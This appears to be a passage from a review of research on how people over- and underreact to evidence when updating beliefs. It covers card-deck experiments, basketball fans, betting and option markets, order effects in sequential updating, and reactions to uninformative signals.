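Most of the evidence that people revise too little comes from fairly informative chips. In the 21 papers on symmetric two-urn problems in Benjamin's review, the majority colour made up at least 60 percent of the urn whenever subjects saw a single chip. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, tested what happens below 60 percent. People underreact less as the two urns become more alike, so the three economists expected them to overreact once the urns were alike enough. They call the two errors overinference and underinference because both concern how much a person reads into a signal, apart from any misuse of the prior.

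### Knowing which way to move but not how far

A good poll raises a candidate's chances, and a manager's praise raises the chance of a promotion, but few people could say by how much. Someone who can tell only whether news is good or bad will revise her estimate by the same moderate amount every time, which is too much after weak news and too little after strong news. If she has a rough idea of how strong the news is, and knows that it is rough, she will still shift her revision towards that moderate amount, making the same two errors on a smaller scale.

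In the formal model, signal strength S is measured in log odds. The person always gets a signal's direction right. Her estimate of its strength is right on average and tends to be higher for stronger signals, but it is never perfect. Her final view of the strength lies between this estimate and her expectation of how strong such signals usually are. Augenblick and colleagues prove from these assumptions that there is exactly one crossover strength, and that on average she overreacts to signals below it and underreacts to signals above it. This holds even if she does not combine the estimate and the expectation as a Bayesian would.

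To get a formula they add that strengths vary from signal to signal, and estimates vary around the true strength, according to log-normal distributions. If the person combines the two optimally, then

average perceived strength = k × S^β, where β = σ_S² / (σ_S² + σ_e²)

Here σ_S² is the variance of log strength across signals, and σ_e² is the variance of the error in her estimate of log strength. If her estimates are perfect, β and k are both 1 and she is a Bayesian. As the error grows, β falls toward 0, where every signal seems equally strong. The constant k depends mainly on the strength she expected beforehand. Perceived and true strength are equal at the crossover, S = k^(1/(1−β)).

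Edwards's group would have called this a theory of misperception, though in their version people always underrated the evidence. The model of a "non-believer" in the law of large numbers cannot explain the pattern, because a non-believer judges a single chip correctly whatever the urns contain. Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber proposed a more similar model in 2023, in which people who are unsure how to process a signal move their answer towards the prior and so revise too little on average. Augenblick and colleagues expect that result when people are unsure even which way to revise. When the direction is obvious, they argue, people instead treat the signal as closer to typical strength than it is. Graeber, Roth and Sammon (2025), in *Coarse Categories in a Complex World*, study a similar idea with company earnings, which investors see both as a dollar figure and as a "beat" or a "miss". They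 hypothesise that people with little spare processing capacity still tell the categories apart but distinguish less finely within them.

### One card from two decks

Augenblick and colleagues recruited 500 people online for Study 1a in March 2021. A computer chose a green or a purple deck with equal probability and drew one card from it. One deck contained mostly spades and the other mostly diamonds, usually in mirror-image proportions. Participants knew how many cards of each suit each deck held, saw the suit of the drawn card and stated the probability that it came from each deck. The majority suit's share ranged from 50.5 to 95.3 percent. The decks had 337 or 1,665 cards, so that people had to use awkward fractions such as 202/337. Each participant answered 12 such questions. Five participants, picked at random, received a bonus of either $100 or $10, and accurate answers raised the chance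 of receiving $100.

Nearly everyone moved in the right direction, and the average perceived strength rose with the true strength, but too slowly. The estimates were k = 0.88 and β = 0.76, which imply that people revise too much when the majority share is below 64 percent and too little when it is above. The table applies the fitted formula to five decks.

| Majority share, which is also the Bayesian answer | Answer implied by the formula | Perceived strength divided by true strength |
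|---|---|---|
| 0.505 | 0.511 | 2.3 |
| 0.55 | 0.565 | 1.3 |
| 0.64 | 0.64 | 1.0 |
| 0.70 | 0.685 | 0.9 |
| 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.7 |

People therefore doubled the strength of a card only when it carried almost no information. Someone who doubled the strength of a 0.55 card would answer 0.60, whereas the formula gives 0.565, or about 0.58 with the estimates from the follow-up experiment. The errors on weak signals are tiny in percentage points, but they could accumulate. Twenty green signals of strength 0.02 should together move a Bayesian from 0.50 to 0.60, but a person who saw them one at a time and more than doubled the strength of each would end at about 0.71.

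Rounding could explain some of the overreaction to the weakest signals. A person who answers in whole percentage points and changes their estimate at all must say at least 51 percent after a 0.505 card, which implies a signal twice as strong as the card really is. Two findings are evidence against rounding as the whole explanation. When the two decks were identical, so the card carried no information, 96 percent of answers were exactly 50 percent, which shows that people did not feel obliged to change their estimate. The overreaction also appeared in a later experiment where the prior was one third, which put the nearest round number in a different place.

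The model implies that the effect should be stronger in people whose estimates are less precise. Precision can't be observed, so Augenblick and colleagues used stand-ins for it. The effect was stronger among people whose weights varied more from question to question and among those who scored lower on a three-question test of cognitive reflection. It was also stronger in the early rounds and when the decks were not mirror images of each other, which made the calculation harder. With those decks, β fell to 0.56.

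Study 1b, in March 2024, varied the prior. Another 500 people saw two, three or four equally likely decks, only one of which was green, so the prior probability of green was a half, a third or a quarter. The estimates were k = 0.89 and β = 0.61, with a crossover at 68 percent. Participants gave the prior 0.94 of its correct weight. They neglected the base rate only when the signal was strong, and much less than people did in the classic studies. Allowing for this neglect changed the main result little.

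Both studies infer what people perceive from what they report, which leaves room for other explanations. *Compressed Beliefs* (Zihlmann, 2026) shows experimentally that reports depend on an uninformative default created by the question's design, even when the payments reward honest answers. Some of the muted response to signal strength may therefore come from the answer format. *Belief Bias Identification* (Gonzalez-Fernandez, 2024) estimated many biases together in a laboratory experiment, using each subject's whole distribution of beliefs instead of a single number. The most common bias was the hot-hand fallacy, the belief that a streak will continue, and overreaction looked less common in estimates that allowed for the other biases.

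### Basketball fans

Fractions such as 202/337 might make people reason as they would in a mathematics exam. In Study 2, in April 2024, 500 fans of the NBA, the American professional basketball league, therefore did a task with no stated probabilities for the signals. Each fan saw a situation from a hypothetical game, with the score, the time left, the team in possession and each team's true chance of winning. The next possession ended in a two-point basket or a miss, and the fan gave a new probability. Fans did this for four possessions in each of the four quarters.

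A basket in the first quarter is much weaker evidence of who will win than one near the end of a close game. The researchers took the correct probabilities from an online calculator based on past games. Fans gave first-quarter events about 1.6 times the weight that the calculator implied and fourth-quarter events less than two thirds of it. They switched from overreacting to underreacting around the third quarter.

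The estimates were k = 0.40 and β = 0.41, so fans were even less sensitive to strength than the card players. By the formula, these values put the crossover at a strength of about 0.21, equivalent to a card from a 55/45 deck, whereas the card players overreacted to such a card. The middling value towards which people shrink therefore seems to depend on the setting, as the model allows. The model does not explain where this value comes from, though, so it cannot predict the crossover in a new setting. Augenblick and colleagues acknowledge that they offer only a high-level theory of this default value.

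### A test that needs no right answer

Outside the laboratory, nobody knows what a Bayesian would have believed at each moment. Augenblick and Matthew Rabin published a result in 2021 that avoids this problem by comparing how much a belief moves with how much its uncertainty falls. Movement is the sum of the belief's squared changes over time. The uncertainty of a belief p is p(1−p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and zero at certainty. For a Bayesian, expected movement over any period equals the expected reduction in uncertainty, whatever process generates the signals.

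For a Bayesian, the expected movement in a belief equals the expected reduction in uncertainty. The next belief q must on average equal the current belief p, because a Bayesian would already have made any change they could predict. Expected movement is the average of (q−p)², which therefore simplifies to the average of q² minus p². The expected reduction in uncertainty is p(1−p) minus the average of q(1−q), which simplifies to the same expression because p and the average of q cancel.

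For example, a person initially assigns each of two 70/30 urns a probability of 0.5, sees one chip drawn from one of them, and then learns which urn it came from. Her uncertainty falls from 0.25 to zero, so the total movement in her beliefs should average 0.25.

| Belief in the favoured urn after the chip | Movement after the chip | Average movement when the urn is opened | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
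| 0.6 (underreaction) | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| 0.7 (Bayesian) | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 (overreaction) | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.31 |

Someone who overreacts has to take back too much later, so her beliefs move more than her learning justifies. If movement is measured as the sum of squared changes, a belief that rises three percentage points and then falls back has moved by 0.0018 without any reduction in uncertainty. Base-rate neglect also tends to produce excess movement, so the cause can't be identified from the movement alone.

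Augenblick and colleagues used the time left before the outcome to separate weak signals from strong ones. News about a game or a share index is usually a stronger signal of the final result when the end is near. In a simulated contest, the beliefs of people who followed the formula from Study 1a moved too much early on and too little near the end. The beliefs of people who exaggerated every signal by the same factor moved too much throughout.

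### Betting and option prices

The betting data covered more than 5 million transactions on Betfair, an exchange where people bet against each other, for about 260,000 matches in five sports between 2006 and 2014. The price of a bet that pays only if a team wins implies a probability that the team will win. In all five sports, these probabilities moved too much early in the match and too little near the end. In basketball, the switch came around the end of the third quarter, as it had for the fans in Study 2.

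The researchers divided matches into 24 time windows and fitted a line relating average movement to average uncertainty reduction. Bayesian prices would give an intercept of zero and a slope of 1. Every sport had a small positive intercept and a slope below 1, from 0.81 for basketball to 0.95 for ice hockey.

Options on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, showed the same pattern more strongly. Some combinations of options pay out only if the index ends in a given range, so their prices also imply probabilities. In data for 955 expiry dates between 1996 and 2018, the slope was 0.68, or 0.73 after adjusting for investors' attitude to risk. Months before expiry, the implied probabilities moved back and forth even though uncertainty was barely falling. About ten trading days before expiry, movement dropped below the reduction in uncertainty.

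Market prices can differ from traders' beliefs for several reasons. Investors may pay extra for an option that pays out in a crash, when money is worth more to them, so its price overstates how likely they think a crash is. Prices can also respond more strongly to news than individual traders' beliefs do, and errors in recorded prices add spurious movement. The pattern remained when Augenblick and colleagues adjusted for risk in many ways and corrected for noise. They also compare each market with itself at different times, so a constant distortion would not create a switch. Their conclusion still depends on the link between prices and beliefs staying roughly the same as the end approaches, which could fail if, for example, different people trade in the last minutes of a match. The market results therefore support the experiments but would be weak evidence on their own.

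The kind of news matters to investors as well as its strength. Kwon and Tang (2025), in *Extreme Categories and Overreaction to News*, compared 24 kinds of corporate news, including earnings announcements, product launches and mergers. Their theory is that people overreact more to kinds of news that sometimes come with extreme outcomes, because those outcomes come to mind too easily. They found differences between categories that fit this theory. Augenblick and colleagues suggest that memorable extremes may help set the default strength for each kind of news.

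### Strength and weight

In 1992, Griffin and Tversky explained why people are sometimes overconfident and sometimes underconfident. They distinguished the strength of evidence, meaning how extreme it is, from its weight, meaning how reliable it is. In a sample of chips, the strength is how lopsided the proportion is and the weight is the sample size. (Their "strength" is thus only one part of signal strength as defined here.) People attend mainly to strength and adjust too little for weight, so they are overconfident when a small sample has an extreme proportion and underconfident when a large sample has a moderate one. In Benjamin's pooled estimates, subjects also responded far more to the proportion than to the sample size.

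This account explains many of the same findings but cannot explain the new result by itself. One card is always a sample of one with a proportion of 100 percent, so neither sample size nor proportion changes when the decks do. Griffin and Tversky also had some evidence that people respond too little to how different the two urns are, and Augenblick and colleagues extended that finding to nearly identical decks. In Study 1a, participants reacted less to several cards than to a single card that was equally informative. The reduction was about the same at every signal strength, which suggests that neglect of sample size is a separate, additional error.

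### More than two possibilities

Real problems often have more hypotheses than the two used in most urn experiments. Ba, Bohren and Imas (2024) propose a two-stage model in *Over- and Underreaction to Information*. People first simplify the problem by focusing on the possibilities that stand out, then process the simplified problem with some imprecision. The model predicts overreaction when the problem is complex or the signal is noisy or surprising, and underreaction when the problem is simple and the signal precise or expected. Preregistered experiments supported these predictions and confirmed many of the patterns in Study 1a.

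Simplifying a problem can lead people to overreact. Suppose five urns contain 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 percent red chips, and a red chip is drawn from one chosen at random. The Bayesian expectation for that urn's share of red rises from 50 to 66 percent. A person who considers only the 70 and 90 percent urns, because red brings them to mind, arrives at 81 percent, even if she applies Bayes' rule perfectly to those two. When there are only two urns to begin with, there is little to leave out, so imprecision in the second stage matters more and pulls the answer towards the middle.

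The prior also matters. Ba and colleagues predict that people overreact when the prior is concentrated on moderate possibilities, which do not stand out. Their account fits the older experiments Du Charme pointed to, in which a source could have any proportion and subjects did not revise too little. Estimates of a proportion can show the opposite of the weak/strong pattern, so the number of possibilities is probably not the only influence besides signal strength.

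### Inferring a state and forecasting an outcome

People can revise too much or too little on the same evidence, depending on the question they are asked. Fan, Liang and Peng (2024), in *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, told 279 people about firms that were either good or bad. A good firm's monthly share-price growth averaged 100 and a bad firm's averaged 0, with random variation around both. Participants knew the proportion of good firms and the amount of variation, and saw one month's growth for a firm. In one part of the experiment they gave the probability that the firm was good, and in another they forecast its growth in the following month.

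The two answers should be the same number. If the firm has a 60 percent chance of being good, its expected growth next month is 0.6 × 100, or 60. The instructions included this formula, and participants had to pass a test on it.

| | Revised too little | Close to Bayesian | Revised too much | Average revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that the firm is good | 61% | 15% | 24% | 14.3 |
| Forecast of next month's growth | 40% | 6% | 54% | 32.7 |
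| Bayesian | | | | 23.3 |

Participants seem to have used different shortcuts for the two questions. They left the prior unchanged in 30 percent of the probability answers. In 20 percent of the forecasts, they answered 100 after good news or 0 after bad news, as if the firm's type were certain, and in another 12 percent they repeated the growth figure they had just seen. They almost never used these two forecasting shortcuts for the probability question. Forecasts hardly responded to how noisy the signal was. After growth of 90 with even prior odds, the correct forecast is 83 if the standard deviation is 50 and 60 if it is 100, but someone who says 100 gives the same answer in both cases.

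Fan and colleagues then tested other explanations for the gap. One was that people tried to work out the probability first and then made a mistake when using it to forecast. The researchers kept each participant's probability answer on the screen during the forecast, so that the participant could copy it, and the gap remained. Another was that people expected high growth to continue. The researchers changed the outcome to a different variable that depended only on whether the firm was good, and the gap was as large as before.

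The overreaction in forecasts is less robust than the gap between forecasts and probability judgments. When the researchers excluded forecasts outside the range from 0 to 100 and revisions in the wrong direction, forecasters no longer overreacted on average, though they still revised more than when they judged probabilities. In a version closer to the urn tasks, where the signal was only "up" or "down", the average revision was 11.0 for probabilities and 14.2 for forecasts, both below the correct 18.7.

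Fan and colleagues propose that the question changes the shortcut because people rely on whatever number in the problem most resembles the number they have to give. A growth figure resembles a growth forecast more than a probability. When the researchers reworded the probability question as one about a firm's long-run average profit, people used the forecasting shortcuts more often and the gap shrank. The gap also shrank when the researchers asked about growth in the previous month instead of the next, which suggests that timing matters too. Fan and colleagues single out similarity when they summarize the cause in the version published in *Econometrica* in 2026.

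Signal strength was the same in both tasks, so it alone cannot determine whether people revise too much. The middling value towards which people shrink would have to differ between the tasks.

### When the weak/strong pattern breaks

Bastianello and Imas (2026), in *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains*, develop that possibility. In their model, signal strength depends on several features of a problem. For each feature people start from a default based on experience, then adjust it only as far as they attend to the true value:

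perceived feature = attention × true value + (1 − attention) × default

If only one feature varies and people partly neglect it, the result is the pattern Augenblick and colleagues found. If several features vary, neglecting one can make people too sensitive to another.

Their experiment, which they described in a 2025 talk, *Underreaction and Overreaction in Inference and Forecasting*, used firms whose profits vary from month to month. Persistence, written ρ, is the share of one month's deviation from the firm's average that carries over to the next. The shock, ε, is the unexpected part of this month's profit in standard deviations. In simplified form, the signal strengths are

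inferring the type of firm: (1−ρ)ε + (1−ρ)²/2

forecasting next month's profit: ρε

Persistence thus has opposite effects on the two tasks. If profits are very persistent, a shock will last, so people should revise their forecasts a lot. But a firm's long-run average then has little influence on profits in any single month, so the same shock is weak evidence of the firm's type.

Subjects who inferred the type of firm appeared to ignore the true persistence and assume a value of about 0.6, while attending partly to the size of the shock. Suppose the true persistence is 0.9 and, for simplicity, that a subject perceives the shock correctly. For a small shock of 0.2, the true strength is 0.025 and she perceives 0.16. For a large shock of 2, the true strength is 0.205 and she perceives 0.88. She overreacts to both, and the difference between perceived and true strength is five times as large for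 the large shock. But the ratio of perceived to true strength is higher for the small shock, 6.4 against 4.3, so overreaction grows with strength only when it is measured as a difference. No shock is large enough to make her underreact, so the crossover from overreaction to underreaction disappears.

This does not contradict the proof by Augenblick and colleagues, which assumes that estimates of strength are right on average. They note that when people all overlook the same part of a signal, the result holds only on average across many signals of equal strength. In the card experiments, only the composition of the decks varied between symmetric problems, so people had little else to neglect.

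The defaults also help explain why people infer too cautiously and forecast too boldly. Forecasters started from a persistence of about 0.9, which makes a shock seem important for the future. When Bastianello and Imas asked what came to mind, subjects associated inference with coin flips and forecasting with company profits. The researchers then asked about long-run profits, and subjects answered as if persistence were 0.1 when the question appeared among inference problems and 0.9 when it appeared among forecasting problems.

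A theory with an adjustable default could fit almost any pattern after the fact, so it needs independent evidence of what the default is and what people attend to. This evidence can come from asking subjects what comes to mind or from changing what they notice. When the researchers drew attention to persistence by asking extra questions and requesting examples from the subjects' own lives, the subjects became less sensitive to the size of the shock, as the model predicts for people with limited attention to divide.

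## Signals seen one after another: order effects and reliance on one's own last estimate

In most of the experiments described so far, people judged a single signal or a whole sample at once. Outside the laboratory, evidence usually arrives a piece at a time, and people have to revise their own earlier estimates. When the signals are independent and the hidden state stays fixed, Bayes' rule requires order independence, meaning that the same signals lead to the same final belief whatever order they come in. It also requires prior sufficiency, meaning that the next update depends only on the latest belief and the new signal, not on which earlier signals produced that belief or whether the person formed it herself.

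Suppose one deck is 60 percent blue and 40 percent orange, and another is the reverse. Someone picks a deck by coin flip and draws cards from it. Each blue card adds 0.405 to the log odds that the deck is the mostly blue one, and each orange card subtracts 0.405. The table gives the log odds after each card, with the probability in brackets.

| Cards drawn | After 1 | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 |
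|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue, blue, blue, orange | 0.405 (0.600) | 0.811 (0.692) | 1.216 (0.771) | 0.811 (0.692) |
| Orange, blue, blue, blue | −0.405 (0.400) | 0 (0.500) | 0.405 (0.600) | 0.811 (0.692) |

Both orders end at 0.692, as order independence requires. In the second row, the person's estimate after three cards is 0.600. Suppose an experimenter simply tells someone else that there is a 60 percent chance the deck is the mostly blue one. If both people then see a blue card, prior sufficiency requires both to move to 0.692.

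A person can satisfy either requirement and violate the other. Someone who always reports the share of blue cards so far ignores their order, but her last report and the next card are not enough to determine her next report. She reports 0.667 both after two blue cards out of three and after four out of six, and one more blue card takes her to 0.75 in the first case and 0.714 in the second. Someone who gives each new card its correct weight but multiplies her previous log odds by 0.8 needs only her last belief and the new card. Order affects her final estimate, though, which is 0.595 in the first row of the table and 0.686 in the second.

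### A matched question for every update

Researchers can test order independence by showing people the same cards in different orders. Prior sufficiency is harder to test because after the first card each person starts from their own belief, which the experimenter does not control. *The Structure of Sequential Updating* (Sarnoff, 2025) addressed this by asking each person two kinds of question. In the sequential part, participants saw four cards, drawn with replacement from one of two decks, and reported a probability after each. In the one-shot part, they were given a prior and said what they would believe after a blue card and after an orange one. The priors ran from 50 to 95 percent in steps of five points, plus two thirds.

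Each sequential report could then be compared with the same person's one-shot answer for the same prior (or the nearest available) and the same card. If people rely only on their latest belief, the two answers should agree, no matter how biased their updating is.

Sarnoff recruited 240 people online, in four groups of 60. Two groups started from even odds, one with 60/40 decks and the other with 80/20 decks. Sarnoff excluded people who made basic mistakes in at least half of their answers, such as moving their estimate in the wrong direction or not at all, which left 47 and 48 people in these two groups. The results therefore describe fairly careful participants.

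| Cards drawn | Bayesian, 60/40 | Average report, 60/40 | Bayesian, 80/20 | Average report, 80/20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orange, blue, blue | 0.600 | 0.628 | 0.800 | 0.729 |
| Blue, orange, blue | 0.600 | 0.626 | 0.800 | 0.696 |
| Blue, blue, orange | 0.600 | 0.538 | 0.800 | 0.581 |
| Blue, orange, blue, blue | 0.692 | 0.716 | 0.941 | 0.871 |
| Blue, blue, orange, blue | 0.692 | 0.727 | 0.941 | 0.878 |
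| Blue, blue, blue, orange | 0.692 | 0.620 | 0.941 | 0.728 |

### A minority overreacts to the last card

The position of the orange card mattered little unless it came last, and even then most people barely changed their answers. Sarnoff used a clustering procedure to sort participants into two groups by their reports. With the 60/40 decks, 33 of the 47 gave almost the same answer for every order. The other 14 reported 38 points less when the orange card came fourth than when it came earlier. With the 80/20 decks, 11 of 48 people showed the effect, with a gap of 57 points.

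The procedure sorted people by these same reports, so it probably exaggerates the difference between the groups. But people who overreacted to an orange card in third place also tended to overreact to one in fourth place (correlation 0.72), so the habit seems stable. With the 60/40 decks, these people put the probability of the mostly blue deck at roughly one third after three blue cards followed by one orange. The orange card alone would justify 40 percent, so forgetting the earlier cards doesn't fully explain their estimates.

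The overreaction also disappeared after another blue card. The average report was much lower after blue, blue, orange than after blue, orange, blue, but one more blue card brought both averages to about 0.72. If people had worked only from their last report, the average for the first order would have remained lower.

The one-shot answers confirm this. After three blue cards and an orange one, the order-dependent people in the 60/40 group gave estimates 19 points lower than in the matched one-shot question. After blue, blue, orange, blue, their estimates were 13 points higher. Base-rate neglect doesn't explain this recency, the excessive influence of the latest signals. It can produce recency by letting older signals fade, but it would also have made these people react just as strongly to the same card in the one-shot question.

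### Beliefs grow more extreme in a sequence

The people who ignored order also violated prior sufficiency. In the 60/40 group, their final reports were 4, 10 and 13 points higher than their matched one-shot answers when the orange card came second, third and fourth, respectively. Among all participants with the 80/20 decks, the gap after four cards was about 14 points when the last card was blue and 16 when it was orange. The 16-point figure is the least reliable, because some people had already reported certainty and no one-shot question started from certainty.

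More extreme reports were not always less accurate. With the 80/20 decks, when the orange card came second or third, the final reports averaged 0.875 and the matched one-shot answers averaged 0.738. The Bayesian probability given all four cards is 0.941, so seeing the cards one at a time removed much of the usual underreaction. With the 60/40 decks, the final reports averaged 0.721, slightly above the Bayesian 0.692, while the one-shot answers averaged 0.653.

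The one-shot questions always came second and asked about both possible cards in advance, so their format could have caused the gap. Sarnoff therefore compared two groups that both saw sequences. One group started from even odds and saw a blue card first. The other was told that the mostly blue deck had a 60 percent chance, which is what one blue card implies, and then saw the remaining three cards. Among people in the first group who had correctly said 60 percent after the first card, final estimates were 4 to 9 points higher than in the second group. The largest gap, for sequences that ended with an orange card, fell to about one point when Sarnoff included everyone, because counting only people who had said 60 percent had left out many of those who overreact to the last card. For sequences that ended with a blue card, a gap of about 4 points remained.

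The 80/20 decks allowed a neater test. People who saw one blue card reported about 70 percent on average, and almost nobody reported more than 80, while the other group started from a stated 80 percent. Under any rule of Grether's type, the group with the higher starting estimate should still have the higher estimate after both groups see the same cards. But when the orange card came second or third, the group that started lower was 5 points higher by the fourth card.

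### Judging all the cards afresh

Sarnoff argues that people look at the whole set of cards again each time. Two blue cards are as strong evidence as three blue and one orange, yet people who ignored order gave estimates about 7 points higher after the four cards than after the two, although their one-shot answers hardly differed. When the colours were balanced, nearly everyone said 50 percent. People seem to cancel equal numbers correctly but to treat a larger total as extra support for the deck that the cards favour.

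This fits poorly with Griffin and Tversky's results for whole samples, where a larger total with the same surplus made answers less extreme. But Sarnoff's sequences were very short, and participants had committed to a number after every card. The screen also showed all the cards so far but none of the participant's earlier estimates, which made it easier to start afresh than to continue from the last estimate.

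Judging afresh after each card does not explain everything either. If accumulated cards dominated people's judgments, the estimates of the group with a stated prior of 60 percent should have moved towards those of the group that saw a blue card instead, but the gap grew. Two further comparisons within the stated-prior group also give conflicting results. After four cards, people were 18 points more confident when three orange cards and one blue had reversed the prior than when two of each had left it unchanged, although the correct confidence was 60 percent both times. Ignoring the prior completely would produce almost exactly that difference. After only two cards, the equivalent difference was under 3 points.

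### Why Grether's regression fails after the first signal

For a sequence that starts from even odds, replacing each previous belief in Grether's regression with its own equation gives

log odds now = c × (latest signal + d × the one before + d² × the one before that + …)

The equation thus makes a card's influence depend only on how many cards have followed it. It leaves out the total number of cards and whether a card broke a run, and both seem to matter. If people do not rely on their last belief, estimates of c and d from one-shot experiments may be of little use for predicting how people handle a sequence. In a related study, *Dynamic Updating about Menus*, Sarnoff found that the weight people put on signals also changes over time, and that recency effects grow stronger.

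Sarnoff fitted the regression with weights that differed between people, and the fit was poor. In 11 of the 12 sequences, the model underestimated the share of people who gave the most common answer by at least 10 percentage points. Adding a separate weight for conflicting signals improved the fit only slightly. This poor fit is weaker evidence than the matched questions, because the model already fitted poorly after the first card, when there was no history to neglect. Many people gave exactly the Bayesian answer at that point, which a model with smoothly distributed errors cannot reproduce.

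### People distrust their own last estimate

Kang, Agranov and colleagues (2026), in *Do Individuals Treat Their Posterior Beliefs as Sufficient Statistics?*, asked people whether they wanted to rely on their earlier estimates. In the main condition, 427 people solved 20 problems with 60/40 bags of balls. They then practised updating their estimate after one more ball in two ways, starting from their own earlier estimate and seeing the original prior and draws again. For later problems, 68 percent chose to see the draws. In another condition, where people only had to answer the same problem again with no new ball, 60 percent chose to see the draws.

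Many of these preferences were weak. When offered five cents to switch, only 30 percent of people still chose the draws and 13 percent their own estimate. People seem to have preferred the draws because they distrusted themselves, not summaries. Of those who preferred the draws, 76 percent would rather have a computer's Bayesian estimate when it was available. The preference for the draws was also stronger for problems in which people had felt unsure (72 percent) than confident (56 percent). These feelings did not help them choose well, because people who were more accurate when they saw the draws were no more likely to choose them.

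### A signal that breaks a streak

The minority of Sarnoff's participants whose estimates depended on order overreacted to a card that contradicted the ones before it. *Can Agents Add and Subtract When Forming Beliefs?* (Kieren, Müller-Dethard and Weber, 2021) studied this reaction in four online experiments, with 1,482 participants after excluding 579 whose beliefs were too far from the Bayesian answer. A risky asset was either good, with a 70 percent chance of a price rise each period, or bad, with a 30 percent chance. Participants saw six price changes, one of which was in the opposite direction to the other five, and after each change they reported the probability that the asset was good.

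One test of updating checks whether people let a rise and a fall cancel, as they should, because the two are equally strong signals. After two rises and a fall, a person should return to whatever she believed after the first rise, even if that belief was wrong. The test does not require anyone to know Bayes' rule.

After the fall, people did not return to the estimate they held before the last rise. When the asset was good, that rise raised their estimates by 3.0 points on average, and the fall lowered them by 13.7. A Bayesian would have moved by 7.7 both times. If another rise followed, their estimates recovered most of the drop. People overreacted to a contrary signal only after at least two signals in the same direction. When the signals alternated from the start, people treated them as nearly cancelling out or reacted too little to the contrary one.

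Kieren and colleagues attribute the pattern to limited attention. As a streak continues, people come to see their belief as good enough and process each new signal less carefully, until a contrary signal alerts them. Response times fit this account. People answered faster as a streak went on and took longer over the signal that broke it, with longer delays after longer streaks. A mistaken belief in trends or reversals cannot fully explain the pattern, because the pattern persisted when participants knew the future outcomes.

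But base-rate neglect would produce much of the same pattern. For example, someone might weight each signal correctly but give her previous log odds only 0.8 of their correct weight. Three rises take her estimate to 0.70, 0.82 and 0.89, a fall takes it to 0.69, and another rise takes it back to 0.82. The last three signals move it by 7, 20 and 12.5 percentage points. Base-rate neglect also predicts a mild overreaction when a fall follows a single rise, but Kieren and colleagues did not find one. And Sarnoff's matched questions suggest that people who overreact to contrary signals do so because of the sequence, not the prior.

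The researchers found a similar asymmetry in the share prices of more than 1,400 American companies, which reacted more strongly to an earnings surprise when the previous surprise was in the opposite direction. This is weaker evidence of a mistake, because if surprises tend to repeat, a reversal is more informative.

### Signals that carry no information

An uninformative signal should leave beliefs unchanged. Participants in *Fooling Yourself* judged which of two suspects had committed a series of thefts, or which of two urns an experimenter was drawing from. Some clues named neither suspect, and both urns held the same proportion of white balls, so drawing a white ball favored neither urn. A third group read the theft story but, in place of an irrelevant clue, received a message saying there was no new information.

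| | Story with irrelevant clues | Urn with white balls | Story with explicit messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed their report after an uninformative signal | 76.3% | 63.6% | 61.7% |
| Average size of the change, in points | 14.2 | 10.3 | 5.1 |
| People whose updating fitted a rule of resetting to 50% | 36.7% | 21.6% | 8.9% |

Many of the changes were to exactly 50 percent, even when the previous belief was far from it. Someone who resets to 50 percent discards her previous belief, so the timing of an irrelevant clue matters. With the 60/40 decks, three blue cards followed by a blank one would leave her at 50 percent, while a blank card followed by three blue ones would leave her at 77 percent.

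The resets are hard to explain if people judge all the evidence afresh, because they would then include the informative clues. Some people may instead judge only what the latest clue shows. Earlier urn experiments gave mixed results on how common the error is. Troutman and Shanteau found in 1977 that neutral samples pulled estimates towards 0.5, but LaBella and Koehler found in 2004 that people who revised step by step mostly ignored such samples.

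### Confirmation bias and recency

Confirmation bias, the tendency to give more weight to evidence that agrees with what one already believes, seems to be the opposite of what Kieren and colleagues found. In a 2018 study by Bharath Talluri and colleagues, participants watched two successive clouds of moving dots. After the first, they chose which side of a reference line the dots were moving towards, and after the second they estimated the average direction of both clouds. The second cloud influenced the estimate more when it agreed with the earlier choice. The same happened when people averaged numbers. Talluri and colleagues concluded that the bias arises because a choice directs attention towards evidence consistent with it.

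The two biases predict opposite order effects for the same cards. Suppose that a person drawing from one of the 60/40 decks settles on a deck after the first card, then gives agreeing cards 1.3 times their correct weight and contrary cards 0.7 times. Her probability for the mostly blue deck is 0.66 after blue, blue, orange and 0.54 after orange, blue, blue, so her first impression persists. The minority of Sarnoff's participants whose estimates depended on order gave a lower estimate after blue, blue, orange than after orange, blue, blue.

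Differences in the tasks explain part of the conflict. Talluri's participants committed themselves to one side, while Sarnoff's and Kieren's gave probabilities without ever having to pick a deck or an asset type. How often people have to answer also matters. Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn reviewed earlier experiments in 1992 and found that, for short series of simple items, people who responded after every item tended to give recent items more weight, while those who responded only at the end tended to give early items more weight.

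Both biases can also operate in the same person. According to the literature that Kieren and colleagues review, people sometimes overreact to signals that agree with their current belief, and sometimes to contrary signals when that belief is extreme. Suppose someone gives her previous log odds 0.9 of their correct weight and contrary signals 0.8 of theirs. With 70/30 urns, a contrary chip should lower her log odds by 0.847, and underweighting it makes that drop 0.17 too small. But she also loses a tenth of her previous log odds, which is more than 0.17 once her belief passes about 84 percent. She therefore revises too little after a contrary chip when her belief is below that point and too much when it is above. The participants in *Fooling Yourself*, who overreacted to informative signals, also showed confirmation bias.

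## Estimating a fixed proportion from short and long sequences

When people don't know what a source contains, they have to estimate the proportion itself, rather than judge which of several known decks the cards came from. The Bayesian benchmark for a uniform prior is again (h + 1)/(n + 2) after h heads in n flips. In *Imprecise probabilistic inference from sequential data*, Prat-Carrabin and Woodford (2024) showed people successive outcomes of a yes/no event and asked them to estimate its probability. Compared with the benchmark, the estimates moved too little after a few outcomes and too much after longer sequences. Random scatter could not account for this, because the average estimates also departed from the benchmark.

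### Cautious early, too extreme later

A hypothetical subject illustrates each error by estimating the probability of heads at 0.625 after 3 heads in 4 flips and 0.75 after 15 heads in 20.

| Heads | Sample proportion | Bayesian benchmark | Hypothetical subject | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 4 | 0.750 | 0.667 | 0.625 | Underreaction |
| 15 of 20 | 0.750 | 0.727 | 0.750 | Overreaction |

Her second answer equals the sample proportion, but it is still an overreaction because the benchmark is a little closer to 0.5. The gap between the benchmark and the sample proportion narrows as the sequence grows, so an overreaction after a long sequence is usually small in percentage points unless the subject's answer is further from 0.5 than the sample proportion.

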